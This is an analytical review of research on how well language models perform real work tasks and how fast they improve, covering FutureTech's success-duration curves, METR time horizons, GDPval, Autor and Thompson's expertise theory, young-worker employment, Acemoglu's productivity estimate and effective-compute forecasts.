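Partial automation also needs people who can efficiently finish or check the AI's work. MIT Sloan (2026), in announcing the working paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describes automation and human verification as two colliding curves and expects the ability to verify results to become more valuable. Slow review can wipe out the savings from partial automation, as it can with language models. In the made-up example, if checking everything costs 90, the lowest total cost rises from 15 to 105, and the firm is better off without AI. The firm would also have more reason to pay for a system accurate enough to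 run unchecked.

People may also check badly. The model assumes that the worker always brings the result up to the required standard. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the worker catches three-quarters of the mistakes. Then 2.5% of the final results are wrong, which is too many if the firm accepts only 2%. Li and colleagues cite a large experiment in which AI predictions did not always make radiologists more accurate. In other research they cite, people gave the AI's predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI seemed confident.

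That research suggests dividing the cases instead of having people review all of them. The AI handles the cases it is confident about, and people handle the rest. If the AI can safely handle 90% of scans, radiologists read only the other 10%, from scratch. This would preserve most of the savings in the model without requiring people to be good at catching the AI's mistakes. But it works only if the AI can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong, and the model includes only the AI's average accuracy.

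## How well do language models do real work tasks, and how fast are they improving?

FutureTech's main evidence on language models comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, for which Mertens and colleagues asked experienced workers to grade AI output. About 60% of the answers were usable without edits. The models did only slightly worse on long tasks than on short ones, and they improved at a similar pace on both. The researchers compare this to a rising tide, in which success rates climb gradually across most text-based work, rather than a crashing wave, in which AI suddenly masters a few kinds of task at a time. The study is good evidence that language models can do a wide range of work passably, but weaker evidence that workers will experience the change as gradual.

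Most press coverage described an April 2026 preprint with about 17,000 grades for about 3,000 tasks. The July version has 60,845 grades for 6,648 tasks. In April, Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) and Fortune reported more than 11,000 tasks, but that was the number the researchers planned to cover.

### How workers graded the answers

The researchers built the test in four steps:

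1. GPT-4 went through O*NET and picked out the tasks on which a language model could save a worker at least 10% of the time. It chose 11,768 of 18,786.
2. GPT-5 turned each task into six realistic scenarios of about 150 words or less, which had to contain all the information needed for an answer.
3. The researchers gave the scenarios to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, with a limit of 700 words per answer.
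4. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded five answers to a scenario and estimated how long the work would take a person. The researchers did not tell them that AI had written the answers.

The grades run from 1 to 9. A 1 means someone would have to redo the answer from scratch, a 7 that it is minimally sufficient and needs no edits, an 8 that it is as good as average human work, and a 9 that it is better. The researchers recruited the workers on Prolific, an online survey platform, and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible times or other signs of carelessness.

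In one five-minute scenario, the task was to write three restaurant checks for a table that had shared a plate of calamari, normally $12, at half price. A weak answer charged $6 for each half of the plate instead of $3. In a longer scenario, the task was to write a hotel's weekend roster within a budget of 760 working hours. The better answer listed every shift and came to 514 hours. A worse one included a promise to stay within the budget but no total, and the worker found it confusing. Its shifts add up to about 400 hours, which is within the budget, but a manager would have had to work that out.

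### How good the answers were

Across all models and tasks, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Workers graded only AI answers, so we don't know how often a human colleague's work would have passed.

Success rates also varied by occupation, from below 50% for legal work to above 70% for installation, maintenance and repair, according to the MIT Sloan article *How will AI automation hit* (Murray). The scenarios ask for text, so the repair figure covers paperwork and troubleshooting advice rather than physical repairs. The estimates for individual occupations are imprecise, since in the April data the repair figure came from 120 grades and the legal figure from 250.

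The 60% success rate applies only to the tasks GPT-4 selected. If the models failed at all the tasks GPT-4 left out, their success rate across O*NET would be about 38%. Even that would be too high, because a scenario often covers just the written part of a task.

The newsletter post *Rising Tides*, a critique of the April version, points out that GPT-4 was instructed to consider AI advances expected within the next two years. This seems a minor problem, because the instruction could have added tasks that current models can't do but could not have raised the grades workers gave.

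### The success-duration curve

The study's most surprising result is how little the length of a task matters. The researchers fitted this formula to all the grades:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

Here p is the chance that an answer scores at least 7, and T is the number of minutes a person would need for the task. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when success and failure are equally likely and about 0.41 when the chance of success is 60%. The formula gives a success rate of 68% for a 10-minute task, 62% for a 100-minute task and 55% for a 1,000-minute task, which is about two working days. Task length is also a poor predictor of how any single answer will score. By a standard measure, including it improves the fit to the grades by only about half a percent.

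Other researchers have found a much steeper curve for software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times people on a set of tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a similar curve for each model, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is its time horizon. When Mertens and colleagues fitted their own formula to METR's data, the slope was 1.08, four times as steep as theirs. The table shows what each slope implies if a model succeeds at 60% of three-hour tasks:

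| Time a person needs | Slope of 0.27 (work scenarios) | Slope of 1.08 (METR's tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 72% | 93% |
| 18 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 3 hours | 60% | 60% |
| 30 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 300 hours | 47% | 15% |

The steeper slope means a fairly clear boundary between tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, while the model is moderately unreliable at nearly every task if the slope is the flatter one.

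### Why is the curve so flat?

Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations. METR's set includes tasks that take only seconds, which models almost always get right, but leaving out the shortest ones lowered the slope only to 0.99. Combining many models in one curve could also flatten it, but the curves for single models were not systematically steeper.

They think the kind of work may be the most important reason. METR's tasks tend to have a definite solution, such as finding a particular bug, and a single mistake can ruin the result. Many office tasks have a range of acceptable answers. A 12-slide presentation takes longer than a 2-slide one, but a weak slide doesn't make the other 11 useless. In the paper's theory, the slope reflects how quickly the number of steps that must all go right grows with task length.

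This is plausible, but the subject of the work can't explain the difference, because in the April data the slope for computer and mathematical jobs was 0.25, about the same as for all jobs. The difference more likely comes from how the researchers set and graded the tasks. The models METR evaluates have to produce something that passes a test, while in the FutureTech study a worker read at most 700 words of output and judged whether it was good enough.

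This format probably makes long tasks too easy. In one scenario that would take a person a week, the task is to design a nine-month leadership program for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, including selection criteria, a curriculum and a plan for measuring results. A person would produce far more than 700 words in that week, but the model only has to write a convincing summary, which isn't much harder than summarizing a one-day project. The scenario also includes the budget, staff turnover and other constraints, which a person might have spent days collecting. *Rising Tides* also suggests that workers may have graded the long tasks more leniently.

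Errors in the estimated times could also flatten the curve. If some tasks listed as taking 10 hours really take one, the 10-hour and one-hour groups will have more similar success rates. To test this, Mertens and colleagues took the workers' times as correct, assumed METR's slope, and added random errors to the times. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the typical error was a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large.

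The test is too lenient, because the workers' times already contain errors. The true times must therefore vary less than the reported ones, so smaller errors are enough to hide the pattern. Allowing for this lowers the required error to a factor of roughly 2.4, which is not implausible. METR (2026) found in a March analysis of its own methods that 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length, which implies a typical error of about a factor of 2. If FutureTech's workers were equally accurate, the true slope would be around 0.5.

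METR does not seem to have replied to the paper. But in a January post by METR (2026), a main author of its original study had already warned against applying time horizons too widely. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test of paid software jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model would succeed at it. The author had expected price to be a decent stand-in for working time and could not explain the result. The post also reports that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer visually than for software and research.

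A single slope is a simplification even for METR's tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 of them and found that difficulty for AI hardly increased with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but clearly increased outside that range. This doesn't explain FutureTech's result, because about 90% of its scenarios would take a person half an hour or more.

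Task length probably matters less for ordinary office work than for software with a strict test. But the true slope is probably steeper than 0.27, especially for work where the model must find its own information and deliver the whole product.

### How fast the models improved

To measure progress, the researchers used only the leading models of each quarter and added a term for the release date:

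ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0.44 − 0.31 × log₁₀(T) + 0.41 × R

R is the number of years since the start of 2023. A yearly gain of 0.41 in the log-odds raises a success rate from 50% to 60%. For tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, the rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The data show no clear sign that long and short tasks improved at different rates. According to Murray, the failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

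The same equation gives a doubling time of 2.7 months for the length of task that models can do at any fixed success rate. METR's long-run trend for software tasks is a doubling every six to seven months, but this difference alone doesn't show that AI is improving more than twice as fast at office work as at software.

That would be a mistake. The doubling time depends on the slope of the curve as well as on the pace of improvement:

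doubling time in years = 0.301 × slope / yearly gain in log-odds

If the curve is nearly flat, raising it slightly moves the point where it crosses 50% a long way to the right. With the same yearly gain and METR's slope of 1.08, the doubling time would be 9.5 months. The table shows what the flat curve implies for the leading models:

| | Mid-2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 30-minute tasks | 64% | 74% |
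| Success on 1.5-hour tasks | 60% | 71% |
| Success on 25-hour tasks | 51% | 63% |
| Length of task with 50% success | 33 hours | 1,300 hours |
| Length of task with 80% success | 4 seconds | 2.5 minutes |

An improvement of 10 to 12 percentage points therefore becomes a fortyfold increase in task length. The 1,300-hour figure, almost eight months of full-time work, is far outside the data, since only about a tenth of the scenarios would take a person more than 25 hours. It also assumes a 50% success rate, and at 80% the same models can do only 2.5 minutes of work.

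Task-length estimates are also very sensitive to small revisions. The April version put the length for 50% success in mid-2024 at three hours, and the July equation puts it at about 33 hours, even though the estimated success rate on three-hour tasks rose only from 50% to 58%. The researchers recognize the problem and prefer to measure progress by success rates.

How fast success rates rise on a given task is easier to compare. METR's doubling time of 6.5 months, with a slope of 1.08, is equivalent to a yearly gain of 0.60 in the log-odds of success. A task with a 60% success rate would reach 73% in a year at METR's pace and 69% at FutureTech's. So models seem to have improved somewhat faster on software, the opposite of what the doubling times suggest.

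Time horizons work better for METR because its curves are steeper, but they are still imprecise. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Without the publicly available tasks, the estimate drops to about 7 hours. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

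### Does a flat curve mean gradual change?

"The key point is that this gives us time," Mertens said in Murray's article. Axios went further and concluded that AI would not replace workers in large numbers. The study can't show that, because it measured answer quality.

The evidence for gradual progress comes from the yearly gain in success rates, which determines how quickly models go from mostly failing a given task to mostly succeeding. At a gain of 0.41 in log-odds a year, a success rate takes almost seven years to rise from 20% to 80%. This holds whatever the slope, because the slope compares tasks of different lengths at one moment.

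A flat slope by itself could make the effects on work more sudden. Suppose firms use AI for a task only once it reaches some fixed level of reliability. If we extend the equation into the future, short and long tasks reach that level at nearly the same time:

| Reliability a firm requires | 30-minute tasks | 25-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Spring 2026 | Fall 2027 |
| 90% | Spring 2028 | Summer 2029 |
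| 95% | Early 2030 | Mid-2031 |
| 98% | Mid-2032 | Fall 2033 |

These two lengths cover the middle 80% of the scenarios. In every row, the longer tasks follow about 1.3 years after the shorter ones. If the slope were 1.08 and models improved at the same pace, the gap would be 4.5 years, and workers with longer tasks would have much more time to prepare. In this respect, the steep curve that the researchers associate with a crashing wave would spread the disruption over more time than their own flat curve would.

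Other differences would spread adoption out again. Judging by the April success rates, legal tasks would reach any given level about 2.7 years after repair paperwork at this pace. Firms also face different costs of review and deployment, and they tolerate different error rates, since a small mistake is easy to fix in an invoice but might lead to a lawsuit in a contract. Widespread adoption within a year or two is therefore possible, but this evidence doesn't make it likely.

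Averages can also hide sudden changes. If 100 tasks each went from certain failure to certain success overnight, but on dates scattered over ten years, the average success rate would rise smoothly by about ten percentage points a year. Each worker whose job depended on one of those tasks would still experience a sudden jump. The study has about five grades per scenario, all for different models and nearly always from one worker. This is enough to follow broad groups of tasks, but not to rule out jumps in particular ones. The similar progress across job families makes it unlikely that a whole occupation changed at once during the period.

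### Newer models

The newest models in the study were released in August 2025, and each had to answer in a single response, without files, tools or a chance to test its work. The study's success rates therefore probably underestimate how well AI systems of late 2026 can do these tasks, even if the simple scenarios made the rates too high for the models tested.

OpenAI's GDPval, first published in 2025, is a more demanding test. Professionals in 44 occupations based its tasks on their own work, and the tasks take an experienced person about seven hours on average. The models receive reference files and can produce documents, slides or spreadsheets. Other professionals compare the result with a human expert's version without knowing which is which.

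In the original test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert in about 48% of comparisons. FutureTech used a similar standard, work of at least average quality, and its curve for models released in 2025 gives about 51% on seven-hour tasks. The agreement is encouraging, although the original test compares AI with an actual expert and FutureTech's compares it with a worker's idea of average work.

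The scores then rose much faster than the FutureTech trend. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. At the trend's yearly gain of 0.41 in log-odds, a score of 48% in August 2025 would have reached about 54% by March 2026.

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The 83% is for the best model, while FutureTech averages several leading models in each quarter, including smaller ones. When AI and human work are close in quality, a modest improvement can also reverse the results of many comparisons between them. And OpenAI designed the test, so its developers know what kind of work scores well. But the gap is large enough to suggest that progress on well-specified office work sped up after the last models in the survey were released.

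METR's results for software also beat expectations. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast "much too conservative."

Success on a well-specified task may still be a poor guide to work that requires judgment. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Models kept improving exponentially on some of the tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also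 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by checking the answers automatically, which is much harder when a good answer is a matter of judgment.

FutureTech's scenarios fall somewhere between tasks a program can check and the less defined work of real jobs. No program can check a leadership plan, but the instructions specify exactly what it should contain. In real jobs, deciding what to include is often part of the work.

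### The projection for 2030

Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, the leading models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. The April version projected 80% to 95% by 2029. Both projections are for minimally sufficient work, so the 2030 figure does not mean that AI will match a good employee on 97% of tasks.

It is better to read the projection as what would happen if the pace of 2024 and 2025 continued than as an upper bound. The researchers call it an upper bound because growth in computing and progress in algorithms may slow. But an upper bound also has to allow for faster progress, and the GDPval scores suggest that progress has already been faster.

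Its upper end is particularly uncertain. Most of the observed success rates were between about 40% and 70%, so how quickly they approach 100% depends on the shape of the curve. The researchers got similar results with a second type of curve, but both types assume that success rates can get arbitrarily close to 100%. The workers' grades may not allow that. If workers rejected 5% of answers regardless of quality, for example because they misread them or disliked the format, the measured rate could never exceed 95%.

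For many uses, the last few percentage points of a model's success rate matter most. The METR author noted in January that some tasks, where mistakes are costly and hard to spot, are worth automating only at a success rate of at least 98%. To measure even 99%, METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length and almost no grading errors. FutureTech has enough scenarios, but its grades are probably not reliable enough. Its data can show whether models are improving from 60% to 80%, but are much less useful for telling 97% from 99%, even though a model at 97% makes three times as many mistakes.

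## What does the evidence imply for wages, jobs and growth?

When a machine takes over part of a job, pay for the remaining work can rise or fall. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the direction depends on which tasks the machine takes over. If it takes over the easy ones, the remaining work requires more expertise on average, so pay rises and fewer people qualify. If it takes over the hard ones, more people can do the remaining work, so employment grows and pay falls.

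Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose work computers changed. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with harder problems, such as accounts that don't match. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell by 32%, to 1.11 million, and their real hourly pay rose by 39%. Inventory clerks no longer had to calculate prices, but they still counted and stocked goods. The number of inventory clerks rose by 175%, to 1.48 million, and their pay fell by 13%. The two jobs could have been rated as equally threatened on a measure of exposure to automation.

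### A ladder of tasks

The model ranks expert tasks from 0 to 1 by the expertise they require. A worker with expertise of 0.6 can do every task up to 0.6 and none above it. Automation starts with the lowest-ranked tasks and moves up. To hold a job, a worker must be able to do all the tasks in it that machines can't. Every job also includes generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that anyone can do and that machines never take over.

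In this model, a job whose hardest task has difficulty 0.6 still requires an expert when machines can handle tasks up to 0.4, and that expert gets more done and earns more. When machines reach 0.6, only the generic tasks remain, so anyone can do the job. Newcomers arrive, and pay drops at once to the level of unskilled work. Experts therefore benefit from automation until just before it makes their expertise worthless, so years of rising pay don't show that a job is safe. Automation always increases total output in the model, but it also always leaves some workers worse off.

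The model also assumes that when a job's output gets cheaper, customers buy so much more of it that their total spending on it rises. Without that assumption, there might be fewer accounting clerks simply because each one does more and firms need no more accounts. Autor and Thompson concede that this alternative is plausible. Which explanation is right matters for policy, because training more accounting clerks would help if too few people qualify but not if firms have all the clerks they need.

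### Measuring expertise by vocabulary

To test the model, the researchers used the words in official task descriptions to infer how much expertise each task requires. They assumed that experts use words that are rare elsewhere and specific to one field. "Luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer than "color" in school and college texts, so a task described with "luminance" counts as requiring more expertise. A task's expertise score is the average over the words in its description, and a job's score is the average over its tasks.

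Some of the method's scores are odd. Managers, for example, score too low because the descriptions of their work are full of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". But the scores do predict pay. In 2018, jobs that scored one standard deviation higher on expertise paid about 31 log points more, or 17 after accounting for workers' education.

The researchers then compared the task descriptions of 1977 with those of 2018 for 303 occupations. A language model converted each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which let them match tasks whose wording had changed. Tasks without a match counted as removed or added. They related these changes to pay and employment from 1980 to 2018:

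| Change in a job over a decade | Predicted change in pay | Predicted change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks grows by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

At that rate of rising expertise, a job would end up with about 7% higher pay and 18% fewer workers after 38 years than if its expertise had stayed the same. More tasks raise both pay and employment, as expected when a job has more work to do. The theory's distinctive prediction is that rising expertise moves pay and employment in opposite directions, and the data in the first row support it. But changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the variation between occupations in pay growth and 2% in employment growth, so they are a poor guide to the future of any single job.

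These correlations don't show that automation was the cause. For a stricter test, the researchers used routine tasks, which follow explicit rules and were therefore the easiest for computers to take over. Routine tasks made up about half of the tasks in 1977 but two-thirds of those that later disappeared. The researchers calculated how each job's average expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks. This predicted later changes in pay well, but it predicted employment only after they left out four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators and textile machine operators.

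In those four jobs, machines or foreign competitors took over most of the work, leaving little for people to specialize in. The theory describes jobs that survive automation but can't be used to predict which ones will.

### Proofreaders and taxi drivers

Autor and Thompson often illustrate the theory with two other jobs. In 1977, a proofreader compared the proof with the original side by side on a reading board, a task with one of the lowest expertise scores in the job. Computers removed much of this work. "Now it's about helping people write," Autor said in Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson explains that GPS navigation replaced the most expert part of a taxi driver's job, knowing the streets.

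In lecture slides from March, Autor and Thompson (2026) show that employment since 1980 has fallen by 60% for proofreaders and risen by 249% for taxi drivers and chauffeurs, compared with a 49% rise in other occupations. Proofreaders' pay rose by 15% relative to other workers', while taxi drivers' relative pay fell by 5% after 2000.

Stanford HAI gives the 249% as growth since 2000, but the slides count from 1980. Taxi employment was already 40% above its 1980 level in 2000, so it grew by about 150% after that. (The slides' heading says 209%, which comes from subtracting 40 from 249.)

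Both cases fit the theory, but neither isolates the effect of expertise. Ride-hailing companies also got around the limits that many cities had placed on the number of taxis, and their apps made it easier to find customers. The number of drivers could have grown for those reasons even if drivers still had to memorize the streets. The decline in proofreading may also partly reflect lower demand, since a writer with a spelling checker needs less help.

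### What the theory predicts for AI

Autor and Thompson's 2026 essay *Beyond Job Displacement* applies the theory to software. They expect AI to do the routine parts of a senior engineer's job, such as standard code and simple debugging, which should raise senior pay. For junior engineers, writing basic code is the expert part of the job. The theory predicts lower starting pay for them but possibly more jobs, because people who know what they want to build could enter the field without deep technical skills.

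This prediction depends on treating junior and senior engineers as separate occupations. If they share one occupation, AI removes its easier tasks and leaves the architecture and design. The theory then predicts higher pay and fewer jobs, with beginners shut out. The theory has no rule for deciding whether two jobs count as one occupation, so it could explain either a rise or a fall in junior hiring after the fact.

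Medicine is a clearer case. If AI can diagnose complex conditions, doctors' expertise becomes less scarce, which puts downward pressure on their pay, while nurse practitioners could take on work that only doctors do now. Licensing rules might prevent this shift, and according to the essay, medical associations will probably resist it.

Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050. They also take seriously the possibility that machines will eventually do all work better and more cheaply than people. Human expertise would then no longer be scarce, and most people would have nothing to sell. Workers now receive about 60% of the value that rich economies produce, and it is unclear who would receive that income instead.

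### Young workers in exposed jobs

Recent US data do show a change for beginners. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Meng and Chen compared employment in the fifth of industries most exposed to language models with employment in all others. The table shows the change between a base year that ended in September 2022 and the last quarter of 2025, in 21 states:

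| Age | Most exposed industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| 22–24 | −13% | +9% |
| 35–44 | +2% | +7% |

Relative to other industries, employment in exposed industries fell by about 20% among young workers but by only about 5% among older workers. The paper's overall estimate implies a gap of about 16% between the two groups.

Similar gaps opened up long before language models existed, though this one is also what one would expect if AI were doing beginners' work. Meng and Chen applied the same classification to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and their aftermaths, and found gaps of about 15% and 18%. Young workers in these industries seem to be vulnerable whenever employers cut back. One difference is that exposed industries lost older workers too in those earlier periods, whereas this time the number of older workers they employ held steady or rose slightly.

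A second source, the monthly household Current Population Survey, gives a weaker result. The gap for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 12% by September 2026, although the number of young people in exposed occupations had hardly changed. When the researchers gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month, instead of letting large occupations dominate, the gap shrank to 2% and was indistinguishable from zero.

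Meng and Chen also summarize other research, which is divided. Three studies point toward an effect of AI:

- Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had weakened in highly exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations kept growing.
- Tucker found fewer young workers in exposed industries in administrative records.
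- Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found slower junior hiring inside firms that had adopted AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no decline in early-career employment linked to AI adoption in Denmark. Baird and colleagues found that companies using the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers, which is consistent with Autor and Thompson's theory. Ozimek and Goldschlag found weaker employment among young adults with and without college degrees. This suggests a cause beyond AI, since language models mostly affect office work.

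The studies of individual firms are the most informative because they measure actual AI use. Their results can still mislead, since firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. It has probably become harder for young Americans to get into jobs exposed to AI, and AI may well have contributed, but nobody has shown how much. Meng and Chen could not rule out monetary policy as a cause, or tell whether employers were hiring fewer people or young workers were leaving sooner. Their data on new hires' pay are also too imprecise to test the prediction that starting pay will fall.

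### Why capability, adoption and jobs move at different speeds

Language models' success rates rose steadily in the FutureTech survey, but employment has changed far less. One reason is that before using a model, firms have to test it and arrange for someone to check its output. They may also still need a person for the rest of the job. If AI does a third of everyone's tasks, the firm still needs every worker until it redistributes the remaining two-thirds.

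A firm that needs fewer people may not dismiss anyone. Suppose it employs 100 people in a junior role and replaces the 20 who leave each year. If AI allows it to manage with 90, it can hire 10 people that year instead of 20. Employment falls by 10% and hiring falls by half, without any dismissals. If a fifth of the staff leave again the next year, the firm needs 18 new people, so hiring almost recovers.

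This makes young workers an early indicator, because they depend most on new openings. But the indicator is unreliable, since a recession or higher interest rates would also reduce hiring. If AI is the cause, a sharp fall in hiring could be temporary, unless firms keep finding more work for AI to do.

The example also shows how jobs could change before AI can do the work. A manager who expects to need 90 people next year might stop hiring now, and if the AI does less than expected, the firm will have to hire again.

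Other effects take much longer. Lower costs can create demand for more of the same work, and new technology creates new kinds of jobs. About 60% of US employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to Autor and Thompson. But they warn that the new jobs usually go to different people from those who lost the old ones. In the Industrial Revolution, working-class living standards took five decades to begin to rise.

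### From the 23% to a growth forecast

FutureTech's automation research has also influenced forecasts of economic growth, mainly through one calculation by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the gain in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital:

productivity gain = exposed share × share worth automating × average cost saving

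The first factor is the share of the economy's work that an earlier study found to be exposed to AI, about 20%. The second is the share of vision work that the 2024 study found worth automating, 23%. Multiplying the two gives 4.6%. Acemoglu takes the cost saving from experiments in which AI saved an average of 27% of labor costs. Labor makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying this saving by the 4.6% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years.

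An April 2024 draft gave 0.71%, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes. Either figure is small compared with US productivity growth, which has averaged about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* At that rate, AI would add about four months of normal progress over a decade. The same article puts Acemoglu's estimate for total output at 1.1% to 1.6%, which is higher because firms would also invest more.

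The 23% is the weakest number in the calculation. It describes computer vision, but the other two factors are mostly about language models. It also assumes that each firm builds its own system, whereas firms buy language models by the token. And it reflects costs at the time of the study, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that automation gets no cheaper. The table shows how much difference each factor makes:

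| Assumptions | Exposed | Worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Each firm builds its own system (2026 vision study) | 20% | 11% | 14.4% | 0.3% |
| Half of exposed work is worth automating | 20% | 50% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| One system per task for the whole economy (2024 vision study) | 20% | 88% | 14.4% | 2.5% |
| All exposed work is worth automating | 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
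| The same, with twice the cost saving | 20% | 100% | 28.8% | 5.8% |
| The same, with half the economy exposed | 50% | 100% | 28.8% | 14.4% |

Raising the 23% to 100% would multiply the result by about 4.3, and AI would still add less than 0.3 percentage points to growth each year. Forecasting much faster growth requires changing the other factors as well. The values in the last row imply about 1.4 points a year.

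Firms are unlikely to save 28.8% of total costs on half of everything the economy produces within ten years, given how slowly they have to test and reorganize. But those assumptions are not absurd. In GPT-4's ratings, a language model could save at least a tenth of the time on 63% of all O*NET tasks. A 28.8% saving in total costs would require saving about 54% of the labor, slightly less than in the earlier example in which a worker took five minutes to review an hour's worth of AI work.

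The higher rows also overstate the average saving. A task that has only just become worth automating saves the firm almost nothing, so the average should fall as firms automate more tasks, unless AI keeps getting cheaper or better. The formula is an approximation for small changes and becomes less reliable as the gain grows.

Acemoglu thinks even the 0.66% estimate could be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Many other tasks depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success. The low success rate for legal work in the FutureTech survey gives this argument some support.

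The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects instead that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. The formula counts only savings on work that people already do. Applied to the airplane, it would have counted only the savings on train tickets. If AI leads to new products or speeds up research, the gains could be many times larger than any in the table, and FutureTech's studies of task costs can't measure them.

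For existing work alone, a productivity gain of 1% to 3% over ten years seems more reasonable than 0.66%, given the evidence. A gain of that size would be hard to detect in national statistics, but particular groups could still see large changes. For example, entry-level openings could fall sharply if the savings came mostly from hiring fewer beginners.

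## What does the evidence imply for forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters often combine growth in computing and algorithmic efficiency into one quantity, effective compute, which is the number of FLOPs in a training run multiplied by how many times more efficient the methods are than those of some starting year. If training compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, effective compute grows 11.2-fold. Better algorithms account for 43% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, so errors in estimating algorithmic progress can make a forecast far off even if its assumptions about chips and budgets are right.

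Multiplying the growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency assumes that efficiency would keep growing even if compute stopped growing. In FutureTech's scaling experiments, the largest efficiency gains grew with the size of the training run, which casts doubt on this assumption. But AI may speed up research, which could make progress faster than past trends suggest.

### Where the rate enters the forecasts

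In AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI surpasses the best human researchers by late 2027. The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and treats AI's help with research as a multiplier on that half. A multiplier of 1.5 means a developer makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. If algorithmic efficiency normally grows 2.8-fold a year, this multiplier would raise the yearly gain to 2.8^1.5, or 4.7-fold, and effective compute would grow about 19-fold a year instead of 11.2-fold.

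The group's later model, released at the end of 2025, calculates this feedback step by step. Effective compute determines how much of the coding AI can do and how good its research judgment is. These two factors, together with human work and the compute available for experiments, determine how fast efficiency grows, and greater efficiency raises effective compute again.

GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy, uses effective compute to determine what share of tasks AI can do. Developers raise effective compute by buying chips and paying for hardware and software research.

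Gundlach and colleagues object that AI 2027 and GATE assume smooth gains in efficiency regardless of the level of compute. Forecasts also depend on the assumed rate of these gains, and estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year across different models and measures. With compute growing 4-fold a year, effective compute would rise a thousandfold in 3.7 years at the lowest rate and 1.3 years at the highest. If compute stopped growing, the same rise would take 15 years at the lowest rate and 1.7 years at the highest.

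The 60-fold figure is for catching up with existing models, not for building better ones. A commenter on MIRI's post also objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drive the result. Many people believe the developers of these two models used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less compute.

### If compute stopped growing

Suppose training compute has been growing 4-fold a year and then stops. The table shows what happens to effective compute if some share of the 2.8-fold yearly gain in efficiency depended on that growth:

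| Share of efficiency growth that depends on growing compute | Yearly efficiency gain after the halt | Growth in effective compute over five years | Time until effective compute has grown a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8-fold | 172-fold | 6.7 years |
| Half | 1.7-fold | 13-fold | 13 years |
| 88% | 1.13-fold | 1.9-fold | 56 years |
| All | none | none | never |

In every row, effective compute would have risen a thousandfold in 2.9 years and 176,000-fold in five years if compute had kept growing. We can therefore learn little about which row is right from a period in which compute rose steadily.

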